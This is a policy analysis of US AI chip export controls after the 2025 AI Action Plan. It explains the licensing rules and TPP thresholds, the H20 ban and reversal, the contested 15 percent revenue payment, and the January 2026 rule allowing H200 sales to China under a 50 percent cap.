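# US Chip Export Controls After the 2025 AI Action Plan: Enforcement Goals and Actual Decisions

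## How chip export controls work and what the July 2025 plan recommended

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, and of the machines that make those chips. On July 23, 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that federal agencies tighten enforcement of the chip controls and add new controls on chipmaking equipment. Over the next sixteen months the administration prosecuted chip smugglers and restricted Chinese companies' use of chips held abroad. It also licensed two AI chips from the American designer Nvidia, the H20 and the much more powerful H200, for sale to China.

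Some of those decisions are contradictory, but others only look that way because a chip can be subject to export controls and still be exported to China legally. Any comparison with the plan therefore has to start with how the controls work.

### Licenses, lists and foreign-made goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules for most commercial technology, decides on license applications and investigates violations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) summarizes the Act, which lets the agency keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and regulate exports from the United States as well as shipments between or within foreign countries. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take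 comments before adopting it, and the January 2026 revision took effect the day it was published. An administration can therefore widen or narrow the controls with little procedural delay, so procedure probably doesn't explain why a recommendation isn't adopted.

The US can require an export license based on the item, the recipient or the use. For items, BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the code and the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

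Exports of technology on the list have not always required a license. The Congressional Research Service brief *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that about $22.6 billion of US exports to China in 2020 involved listed technology, and that BIS required licenses for $478 million of it, or 2.1 percent.

When an exporter needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the application unless something is wrong with it. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application without leaning either way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason not to, though BIS clarified in 2023 that this policy still allows individual approvals (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Much of the review policy's effect is on whether companies apply in the first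 place. In January 2026, BIS moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review without changing the license requirement. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they think they have a chance.

The Entity List is the main control on recipients. BIS adds foreign organizations to it when it judges their activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters then need a license to supply them. The list includes Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. BIS can still license exports to listed companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it reportedly licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. The list covers only the organizations that BIS names. In November 2020,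 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium with Chinese government ties. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, so US controls would not bind Nvidia very tightly if they stopped at the US border. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to foreign-made goods whose maker used certain US technology, software or equipment, which advanced chip factories everywhere depend on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed the rule at chips for Huawei in 2020 and at advanced AI chips generally in 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS extended it beyond China and Macau to more countries from which chips might be diverted, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule now covers every destination.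 The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 scheme of worldwide tiers for chip exports. Foreign companies therefore have to follow US law on goods that may never enter the United States. The rule also gives Washington a way to threaten allied governments, which the plan uses.

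Controls on end uses generally apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this limits companies' liability for what happens to their products. BIS tries to narrow this gap in liability with "red flags", circumstances in which a seller must ask more questions before shipping. One red flag it added in 2023 applies when a Chinese customer orders a chip from a foreign factory and the chip combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use.

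### The 2022 and 2023 controls, and how they measure a chip

BIS issued the first controls of the current kind on October 7, 2022, requiring licenses to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. A chip needed a license if it combined high computing power with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offering the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS brought both under control. It dropped connection speed as a criterion, the National Law Review reported, and added a limit on how densely a chip packs its computing power. It also extended the license requirement to other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Nvidia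 then designed another chip, the H20.

The unit of account in these rules is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. Neural networks consist largely of such operations. Industry convention counts each one as two, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the length puts the different speeds on one scale. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. Speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping the zeros in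 sparse data do not.

In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 by performing either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 2,368 (148 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same (296 × 8). The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,832, or 6.7 times the H20's.

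The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the silicon that does the computing. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Together the two measures give four ways for a data-center chip to fall under the 2023 limits:

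| Code | TPP | Performance density | Does the H20 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | No: TPP too low |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | No: density too low |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | No: TPP 32 points too low |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | No: density too low |

The H200 scores more than three times the first limit, so no further test is needed. Exports of it to China therefore faced a presumption of denial until January 2026.

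The H20 was a closer case, with a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 line. Because its TPP was above 1,600, its density also had to stay under 3.2, which required more than 740 square millimeters of silicon. Nvidia built the H20 on the full-size die of its Hopper generation, about 814 square millimeters, with fewer working cores, giving it a density of about 2.9. The H20 therefore did not need the exception available for chips in the slightly higher 3A090.b tier, under which an exporter notifies BIS and may ship if the reviewing agencies raise no objection within 25 days.

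TPP doesn't account for memory, which is an obvious weakness in a measure of usefulness. Nvidia optimized the H20 for memory bandwidth and for inference (running models after training), so the chip is better at inference than one would expect from its TPP score of 2,368. BIS can go beyond its published thresholds by notifying a company in writing that a particular product needs a license. In April 2025, the government imposed a license requirement on the H20, although the chip had passed every test in the table.

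### What the plan recommended

The plan's export-control recommendations are in the last of its three parts, on international diplomacy and security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the official web version, groups them under three headings: enforcing the controls on AI computing power, closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking, and aligning protection measures with other countries. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the full text in a public database of AI policy documents, includes the rationale that opens the enforcement section: denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power is "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The seven recommendations under these headings vary considerably in how demanding they are.

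The recommendation on location verification is the most weakly worded. The Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council are to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". Although the stated purpose is to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern, a feasibility study or a few rounds of talks with Nvidia would satisfy the literal wording. It does not require chipmakers to build such features or exporters to switch them on.

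The White House used firmer language on diversion, the movement of chips to unauthorized places or users. Commerce is to "establish" a new effort with the intelligence agencies on global enforcement of chip controls. This would include monitoring technical developments in AI computing, to cover all the countries through which chips might be diverted. Commerce "could then" use what it learns to expand end-use checks, the inspections that confirm an exported item is where it should be. The text singles out countries with a high risk of diversion, especially those where BIS has not posted one of its export control officers. The plan therefore recommends the joint effort but presents additional inspections only as a possible result, which is unfortunate for enforcement because inspections are what would actually find a missing chip.

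The plan's only recommendation on chipmaking equipment is that Commerce "develop new export controls on semiconductor manufacturing sub-systems". According to the plan, the United States and its allies control exports of the major machines but not of many components inside them, such as vacuum, gas or laser units. A Chinese company that cannot buy a whole machine may still be able to buy the parts to build or repair one. This is the most concrete of the seven recommendations because one agency has the lead and anyone can check whether it has published a rule.

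The remaining four recommendations concern allies, and are the hardest to pin down:

- Commerce and the State Department are to develop, implement and share information on complementary measures to protect technology, including in basic research and higher education.
- State is to lead a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" to induce key allies to adopt similar controls across the supply chain, and to ensure that they do not sell adversaries what Washington is trying to withhold.
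- The government is to expand controls agreed among smaller groups of countries, without relying only on multilateral treaty bodies. No agency has the lead.
- Commerce and the Defense Department are to coordinate with allies so that they adopt US controls, help develop new ones, and keep adversaries out of their defense supply chains.

In the introduction to the section, before the recommendations, the AI Action Plan says the United States should encourage allies to follow US controls and not to "backfill", meaning to sell what American companies may not. If allies do backfill, the United States should use tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which penalize one country's goods for that country's dealings with another. Both tools can badly hurt allied companies, so an ally might well comply without Washington using them. If neither tool was used later, that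 would not prove that officials had ignored the recommendation. Whether allied governments changed their own rules is better evidence.

### What the plan left out

The export-control sections set no deadlines and assign no money or staff to the additional inspections. The closest thing to a deadline came from Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, who expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That would mean between late January and late July 2026. His expectation was not an order, but it makes it reasonable to ask by December 2026 why a policy has not been carried out.

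A larger omission is that the three sections name no chip that China must not have. They set no TPP limit, do not define "advanced AI compute" and give no guidance on how BIS should review license applications. They refer to "adversaries" and "countries of concern" but never to China by name. This was almost certainly deliberate. In mid-July 2025, about a week before the plan came out, news broke that sales of the H20 to China would resume, reversing the April restriction. The sentence about denying computing power to adversaries is very unlikely to have been meant to rule out a sale that the administration had just agreed to. It is less clear whether it was meant to rule out the H200, which was under a presumption of denial at the time. Nothing in the text suggests changing that.

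The same part of the plan, however, opens with a call to export American AI hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Because of this call, the Congressional Research Service counted the plan's publication among the administration's actions loosening controls. China is plainly not a candidate for the alliance, so the plan can promote exports to partners while denying chips to China, but the two goals conflict when a partner's data center has Chinese customers.

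The plan's export-control sections do not address that case, remote access. A Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in a third country without taking possession of them. In 2023, BIS began requiring licenses for chips going to data centers of China-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, because it feared that these companies would set up servers abroad and train their models there. That requirement did not cover a Chinese company renting from a foreign owner. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals, but it had gone unenforced since May 2025. The government therefore knew about this open gap when it published the plan. BIS returned to the issue only in November 2026, when *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described remote computing through third countries as a way around existing restrictions.

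### How to judge whether a recommendation was carried out

Because the verbs differ so much, a fair test has to judge each recommendation by its exact wording. A recommendation is carried out if the agencies have done what it calls for, such as creating a new control on sub-systems. It is partly carried out if they have done only some of it, or have done it only for some countries or products. It is left undone if there is still no sign of action some months after Kratsios's twelve months ended. It is overridden if the administration made a decision that defeats the recommendation's purpose, for example by suspending a control that served it. Agencies can act without publishing anything, particularly where intelligence is involved, so "left undone" sometimes means only that outsiders can find no evidence of action. Some decisions fall outside this scheme because the plan did not ask for them.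 The main one is the remote-access rule.

Enforcing a control is also different from changing what it covers. Prosecuting someone who ships H200s to China without a license is enforcement, while granting a license for the same chips changes what China may lawfully obtain. Inspections and location tracking do not limit licensed sales, because a licensed chip in Shanghai is where it is allowed to be. An administration can catch more smugglers while approving more sales. Of the plan's seven recommendations, only the two on location verification and diversion are about enforcement. The one on sub-systems would widen controls on chipmaking equipment, and the other four are about aligning allies with US controls. The H20 and H200 decisions changed which AI chips American companies may sell to China, which none of the recommendations address. A licensed sale of H200s to China therefore breaches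 none of them as written, and has to be judged against the plan's preceding statement of purpose, that adversaries should not have advanced computing power.

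## The H20 chip: ban, reversal and the 15 percent payment

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to send the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. BIS imposed the requirement through a written notice to the company, which exporters call an "is-informed" letter, rather than a published rule. The requirement became public because Nvidia had to disclose it to investors.

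According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government required a license for exports to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to the other D:5 countries, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of them. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. TPP measures neither, and BIS had dropped connection speed as a criterion only eighteen months earlier. The April letter in effect filled a gap in the 2023 limits. Officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one.

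One policy group thought the risk that officials cited to Nvidia had already materialized. It wrote that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and that this was "very likely" a breach of existing limits on chips for supercomputers, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. This is the group's assessment, not a government finding.

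The requirement also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading when the company said it expected a $5.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments (Fortune, 2025). The actual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its total revenue. It could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth, according to the statement quoted by TipRanks, so H20 sales for the quarter would otherwise have been about $7.1 billion.

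The charge was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 only for China. The analyst Richard Windsor, cited by Mobile World Live, estimated that the H20 has about 14 percent of the computing throughput of the H100, then Nvidia's best-known AI chip. He thought Nvidia was unlikely to find other buyers. Nvidia later sold some of the stock outside China, but not nearly enough to replace the lost business.

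### Why a chip with a low TPP was worth restricting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and then do a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations. At the theoretical peak speeds of the two chips, the times are as follows:

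| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 2,368 | about 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 4.0 terabytes per second | about 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Time to read 70 gigabytes | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.47 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

The H20 finishes the arithmetic in under half a millisecond and spends the other 17 milliseconds waiting for data from memory, so more computing power would not help. For a single user, the H20 is slightly faster than the H100, even though it has less than a sixth of the total processing performance (TPP).

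That advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, as most commercial services do. The chip then reads the parameters once and applies them to every request, so only the arithmetic grows with the number of requests. By the same figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous requests. Counting the memory that each conversation takes up would raise that number. The H100 is also much faster at reading long prompts and at most training work, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

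The H20 is a poor chip for training a large model but a good one for running it. Its weakness at training was less reassuring by 2025 than when BIS wrote the TPP limits, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and training them by reinforcement learning also requires generating enormous amounts of text. Windsor doubted that the restriction would stop China from producing language models, because he thought chips affect the speed of the work more than the ability to do it. He is probably right, but slowing China down is most of what chip controls can realistically achieve.

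### The July reversal

In mid-July 2025, three months after the letter, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). News reports often called this lifting the ban, which is a little misleading because Nvidia still needed a license for every H20 sale to China. The government had only promised to start granting licenses, and it could stop again without changing any rule.

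Officials gave two main reasons for the reversal: trade and the chip's limited quality. China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, and it had restricted exports of several of them in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the trade deal with China over magnets. He also called the chip Nvidia's fourth best. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump called it old and "obsolete" in August.

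These two reasons are hard to reconcile. An obsolete chip would not have been worth much to Beijing in exchange for magnets, and Chinese companies had been buying several billion dollars' worth of H20s a quarter. The H20 was old in the sense that it had a low TPP and Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation, Blackwell, but neither fact has much bearing on how well it runs models. The two reasons also did not address the supercomputer risk that the government had described in April.

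Nvidia had for years made a better argument, that if American companies can't sell to China, Chinese developers will build on Chinese chips and China's chip industry will grow faster. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that American technology could become the world's standard if US companies were free to compete. This argument at least gives a reason why selling a useful chip might be in the US interest. Whether it is correct depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers would have caught up anyway, which is hard to know.

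Of these arguments, only the claim that the chip was obsolete would make the sale consistent with the plan's stated purpose of denying adversaries advanced computing power. That claim holds for the chip's total processing performance (TPP) but not for its memory bandwidth, the measure the administration itself had chosen in April.

### Fifteen percent

The government did not issue the licenses immediately. In early August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, who reportedly told him, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. Under the agreement that followed, the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 sales and AMD's MI308 sales in China. Administration officials confirmed the deal, and International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI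 Chip Revenue* describes the payment as a condition for the licenses.

Maginative estimated that the payment could raise over $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to their earlier level. That matches the April figures, since 15 percent of $7.1 billion is a little under $1.1 billion. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that the payment could take 5 to 15 percentage points off the companies' gross margins on the chips. Even at the upper end, Nvidia would have been far better off than with no sales and a large stock of unsold H20s.

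Critics objected to the deal on policy as well as legal grounds. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The news aggregator Particle News reported that six Senate Democrats asked the administration to reverse the decision and that House members began drafting a bill to require congressional approval for such deals.

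The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, argued more generally that whether to sell a particular chip to China is a difficult judgment that should rest on the best available security analysis, and that considering revenue makes the judgment worse. This seems right. Taking 15 percent of the price doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and if the chip is safe to sell, there was no security reason to hold up the license. The damage also extends beyond the H20, because collecting a share gives the government a reason to approve the next chip and gives companies and foreign governments a reason to treat any control as negotiable.

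Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS who now works for the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that she was trying to find out whether the arrangement was even part of the licensing process that the April letters had started. The answer matters a good deal for whether the payment was legal.

### Whether the government may charge for exports

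The Constitution's Export Clause forbids the government to tax goods that leave any state for a foreign country. It has no exception for national security or for small amounts. The clause does not apply to user fees, so the government can still charge exporters for services. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, gave Fortune (2025) the example of docking fees at a government-run port.

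The Supreme Court considered the difference between a user fee and a tax in 1998. Congress had imposed a charge on commercial cargo leaving US ports and called it a user fee, but exporters paid a percentage of the cargo's value regardless of how much they used the harbor. The Court struck down the charge as applied to exports because it "bears the indicia of a tax", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China* notes. The 15 percent payment looks even more like a tax. It also rises with the value of the goods, and it's hard to name any service that Nvidia would receive for it apart from the license. Professor Jensen did not see how anyone could call it a user fee.

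The Constitution's Export Clause may not apply to the 15 percent payment. The clause protects goods "exported from any State", and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. An H20 shipped from a factory in Asia to a customer in China may never enter the United States. BIS can still require a license for it under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, but a court might well decide that the chip is not exported from a state. The constitutional objection is therefore less certain than many critics assumed.

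The objection under the Export Control Reform Act applies regardless of where the chip has been. The Act bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing policy at the Commerce Department under President Biden and is now at the law firm Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that a percentage of sales revenue is plainly a "fee" under the Act.

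The government's best defense is to read the statute narrowly and argue that the charge applies to sales, not license applications, because a company that obtained a license and sold nothing would owe nothing. But the statute's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and the narrow reading is hard to reconcile with a deal in which the companies promised to pay in order to get their applications approved.

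The other defense is that the payment was voluntary. The government imposes taxes, whereas Nvidia and AMD agreed to these terms and could have declined them. On this argument, the payment is a contract or a gift, so it is neither a tax nor a fee. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, observes that neither the companies nor the administration called the payment an export tax, partly because such a tax appears to be unconstitutional.

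But the companies' only alternative to agreeing was to sell nothing. The government had created the license requirement in April and was offering relief from it in August in exchange for payment. Courts are generally suspicious when an agency makes people give up a legal protection to get a permit. A ban on license fees would also do very little if an agency could avoid it by waiting for applicants to offer money. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) in September 2025, members of Congress told the administration that it had "extracted" the promises from the companies and that the promises were unlawful under both the Constitution and the Act. The members appear to have the stronger case, at least on the statute.

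A strong case still needs someone to bring it. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing: a concrete injury, which the defendant caused and which the court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would qualify as soon as they paid, but they wanted the licenses, and BIS would decide on their next applications too. Other potential plaintiffs are less well placed:

- Taxpayers generally cannot sue just because the government is acting unlawfully, and here it would be receiving money, not spending theirs.
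- Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue over a loss of legislative power.
- A Chinese customer could claim that it paid a higher price, but it would have to prove that Nvidia had passed on the cost.
- A competing American chipmaker might have a claim if the government refused it a license or offered it worse terms, though it would need to show that it had lost business as a result.
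- Nvidia's shareholders could object to the company handing over money that it did not legally owe, but their complaint would be against its directors.

Unlawful payments of this kind could therefore continue for years without a court ruling on them. Even so, Nvidia warned investors that a government request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation.

### What Nvidia sold, and whether it paid

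The government seems never to have issued a regulation to put the 15 percent payment for the H20 into effect. Kress said in late August 2025 that it had not published one, Fortune (2025) reported. In its securities filing, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia called the payment an "expectation" that officials had expressed. To collect 25 percent of the proceeds from the H200, the administration imposed an import tariff instead, a choice that Heise's *AI Chips for China* attributes to the constitutional ban on export taxes.

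Nvidia sold few H20s to China under the new licenses. Fortune dated the first licenses to July, but Nvidia dated them to August in its filing. Nvidia had shipped nothing under them when it reported its results in late August, and it left H20 sales to China out of its forecast. By its November report, it had sold only about $50 million worth of licensed H20s, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarizes the filing. Press reports in 2025 put the price of an H20 at roughly $12,000 to $15,000, so $50 million would have bought roughly 3,300 to 4,200 chips. Nvidia had sold more than ninety times as much, by value, in the part of a quarter before the April restriction took effect.

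There is no sign that H20 sales to China later recovered. In the three months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia's shipments of all Hopper data-center products to China, including the H20 and H200, accounted for less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue, or under $890 million.

By August 2025 Chinese regulators had become the main obstacle to H20 sales. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had called in Nvidia to discuss whether someone could track H20s or switch them off remotely. Chinese regulators then delayed purchases while they carried out security reviews, according to Particle News. Even without a formal ban, large Chinese technology companies had good reason not to place billion-dollar orders for hardware that their regulator was publicly questioning. Beijing may also have wanted to steer demand toward Chinese chips, which the security concerns would have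 helped it do. The H20 licenses therefore did little to increase China's computing power, as a result of Chinese rather than US policy.

There is no good evidence that Nvidia ever made any part of the payment. Fifteen percent of $50 million in sales would have been $7.5 million, less than 1 percent of the quarterly sum that observers had predicted in August. AMD would also have owed a share of any MI308 sales.

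The most informative account since then is a second-hand one that came from Congress in December 2026. Investigators interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of the sales, then said that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026), published by The Intellectualist, a newsletter with a strong point of view, gives a fuller version. In it, Meeks says that Teter warned the company there was no legal or constitutional basis for transferring its profits to the government, and that the administration came up with the tariff afterwards. If Meeks relayed this accurately, Nvidia's own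 lawyer agreed with the critics, and it would be a little surprising if the company had sent the money anyway.

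## The January 2026 rule opening H200 sales to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and other countries. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," he wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025). A White House official confirmed that he meant 25 percent, up from the 15 percent agreed for the H20, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers would get the same terms. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and its upcoming Rubin generation.

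A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw the decision as a compromise. Trump had refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, but officials believed selling China nothing would help Huawei sell its own AI chips there. Trump did not say how many H200s Nvidia could sell or on what conditions. BIS set the conditions over the next five weeks and published them in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.

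### What BIS changed, and for which chips

The rule moved H200 license applications from a presumption of denial, which some lawyers had described as effectively a ban, to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still refuse an applicant that meets every condition, and applications without the required certifications still face the presumption of denial. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

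To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers all traffic between the chip and its memory. On the manufacturers' published figures, the main chips compare as follows:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,368 | about 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,832 | about 4,800 | Yes |
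| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the TPP ceiling to fit AMD's chip, which is less than half a percent below it. The H200 is about 25 percent below the ceiling. That limit is more than four times 4,800, the TPP at which any data-center chip needs a license.

The H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, so a single user would barely notice the difference. It reads a 70-gigabyte model in 14.6 milliseconds, while the H20 takes 17.5. The H200's much higher TPP matters when a chip serves many users at once or trains a model. The H200 was one of Nvidia's best-selling chips worldwide until Blackwell replaced it, so it would be hard to call it obsolete, as Trump had called the H20.

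Blackwell's lead over the H200 also depends on the task. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures Reuters cited, put Blackwell at about 1.5 times the H200's speed for training models and five times for running them. By these estimates, a Chinese company with H200s would be much further behind in running models than in training them. TPP understates much of the gap in running models because it multiplies speed by bit length. The B200, a Blackwell chip, can process 4-bit numbers at about 9,000 trillion operations per second, while the H200 natively handles numbers no shorter than 8 bits, at about 1,979 trillion. The B200 is therefore about 4.5 times as fast for a model that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic, but its TPP is only 2.3 times as high.

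### Supply for American customers

The applicant, normally the company exporting the chips, makes all the certifications, including those about its customer's behavior. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but set no schedule. A false certification is itself a violation, so exporters have good reason to be careful about facts in their own records. This is a weaker safeguard when they are passing on what a customer in China told them.

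The rule's condition on US supply requires the exporter to show that it will not fill Chinese orders if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a US customer for use in the United States. The condition covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a delayed Blackwell order counts as well as a delayed H200 order. BIS could check compliance by comparing the exporter's order book with its delivery dates. But BIS allows for "normal lead times" without defining them, and when customers routinely wait months for chips, an exporter can call a long wait normal.

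The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert capacity at foundries (contract chip factories) that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. The concern is reasonable because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, and its capacity is severely constrained, as the lawyer Vivian Dong notes in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes analysts' worry that making new H200s for China would displace such chips for US users and leave the United States with less computing power overall.

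Taken literally, the foundry condition would limit exporters to existing stock and spare capacity. But compliance depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made, which nobody can observe. BIS could ask for Nvidia's wafer orders and check whether Blackwell production fell as H200 production rose. Nvidia could still answer that it had reserved the capacity for China from the start, or that something else, such as a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, had limited Blackwell production. That memory comes mostly from separate memory makers, and the foundry condition doesn't mention it. A memory shortage would matter only if it delayed American orders.

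### The 50 percent cap

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap in units shipped, while the regulation itself defines it in TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model, because every chip of that model has the same TPP.

The government has published no US shipment figures for the H200, so suppose that Nvidia had shipped one million of them to US customers by the date of its application:

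- The US total is 1,000,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 billion TPP.
- The cap is half of that, about 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s.
- Those 500,000 chips have the same total TPP as about 3.3 million H20s.
- If Nvidia had already sent 300,000 to China, it could send another 200,000.
- If US customers then bought 100,000 more, a later application could cover another 50,000.

At the cap, Chinese buyers would hold a third of all the H200s in the two countries.

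The cap is based on US shipments since the chip first shipped to US customers, not since the rule took effect. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so its first application could count well over a year of US sales. The cap stops growing once US customers move on to newer chips, but it never shrinks. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X adds its own allowance. The cap therefore puts no fixed limit on the computing power China can buy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. If the cap applied to all of them, US customers must have received nearly 1.8 million of the same models.

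The cap usefully discourages companies from designing chips for China alone, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. If the cap had applied to the H20, Nvidia could have exported almost none to China.

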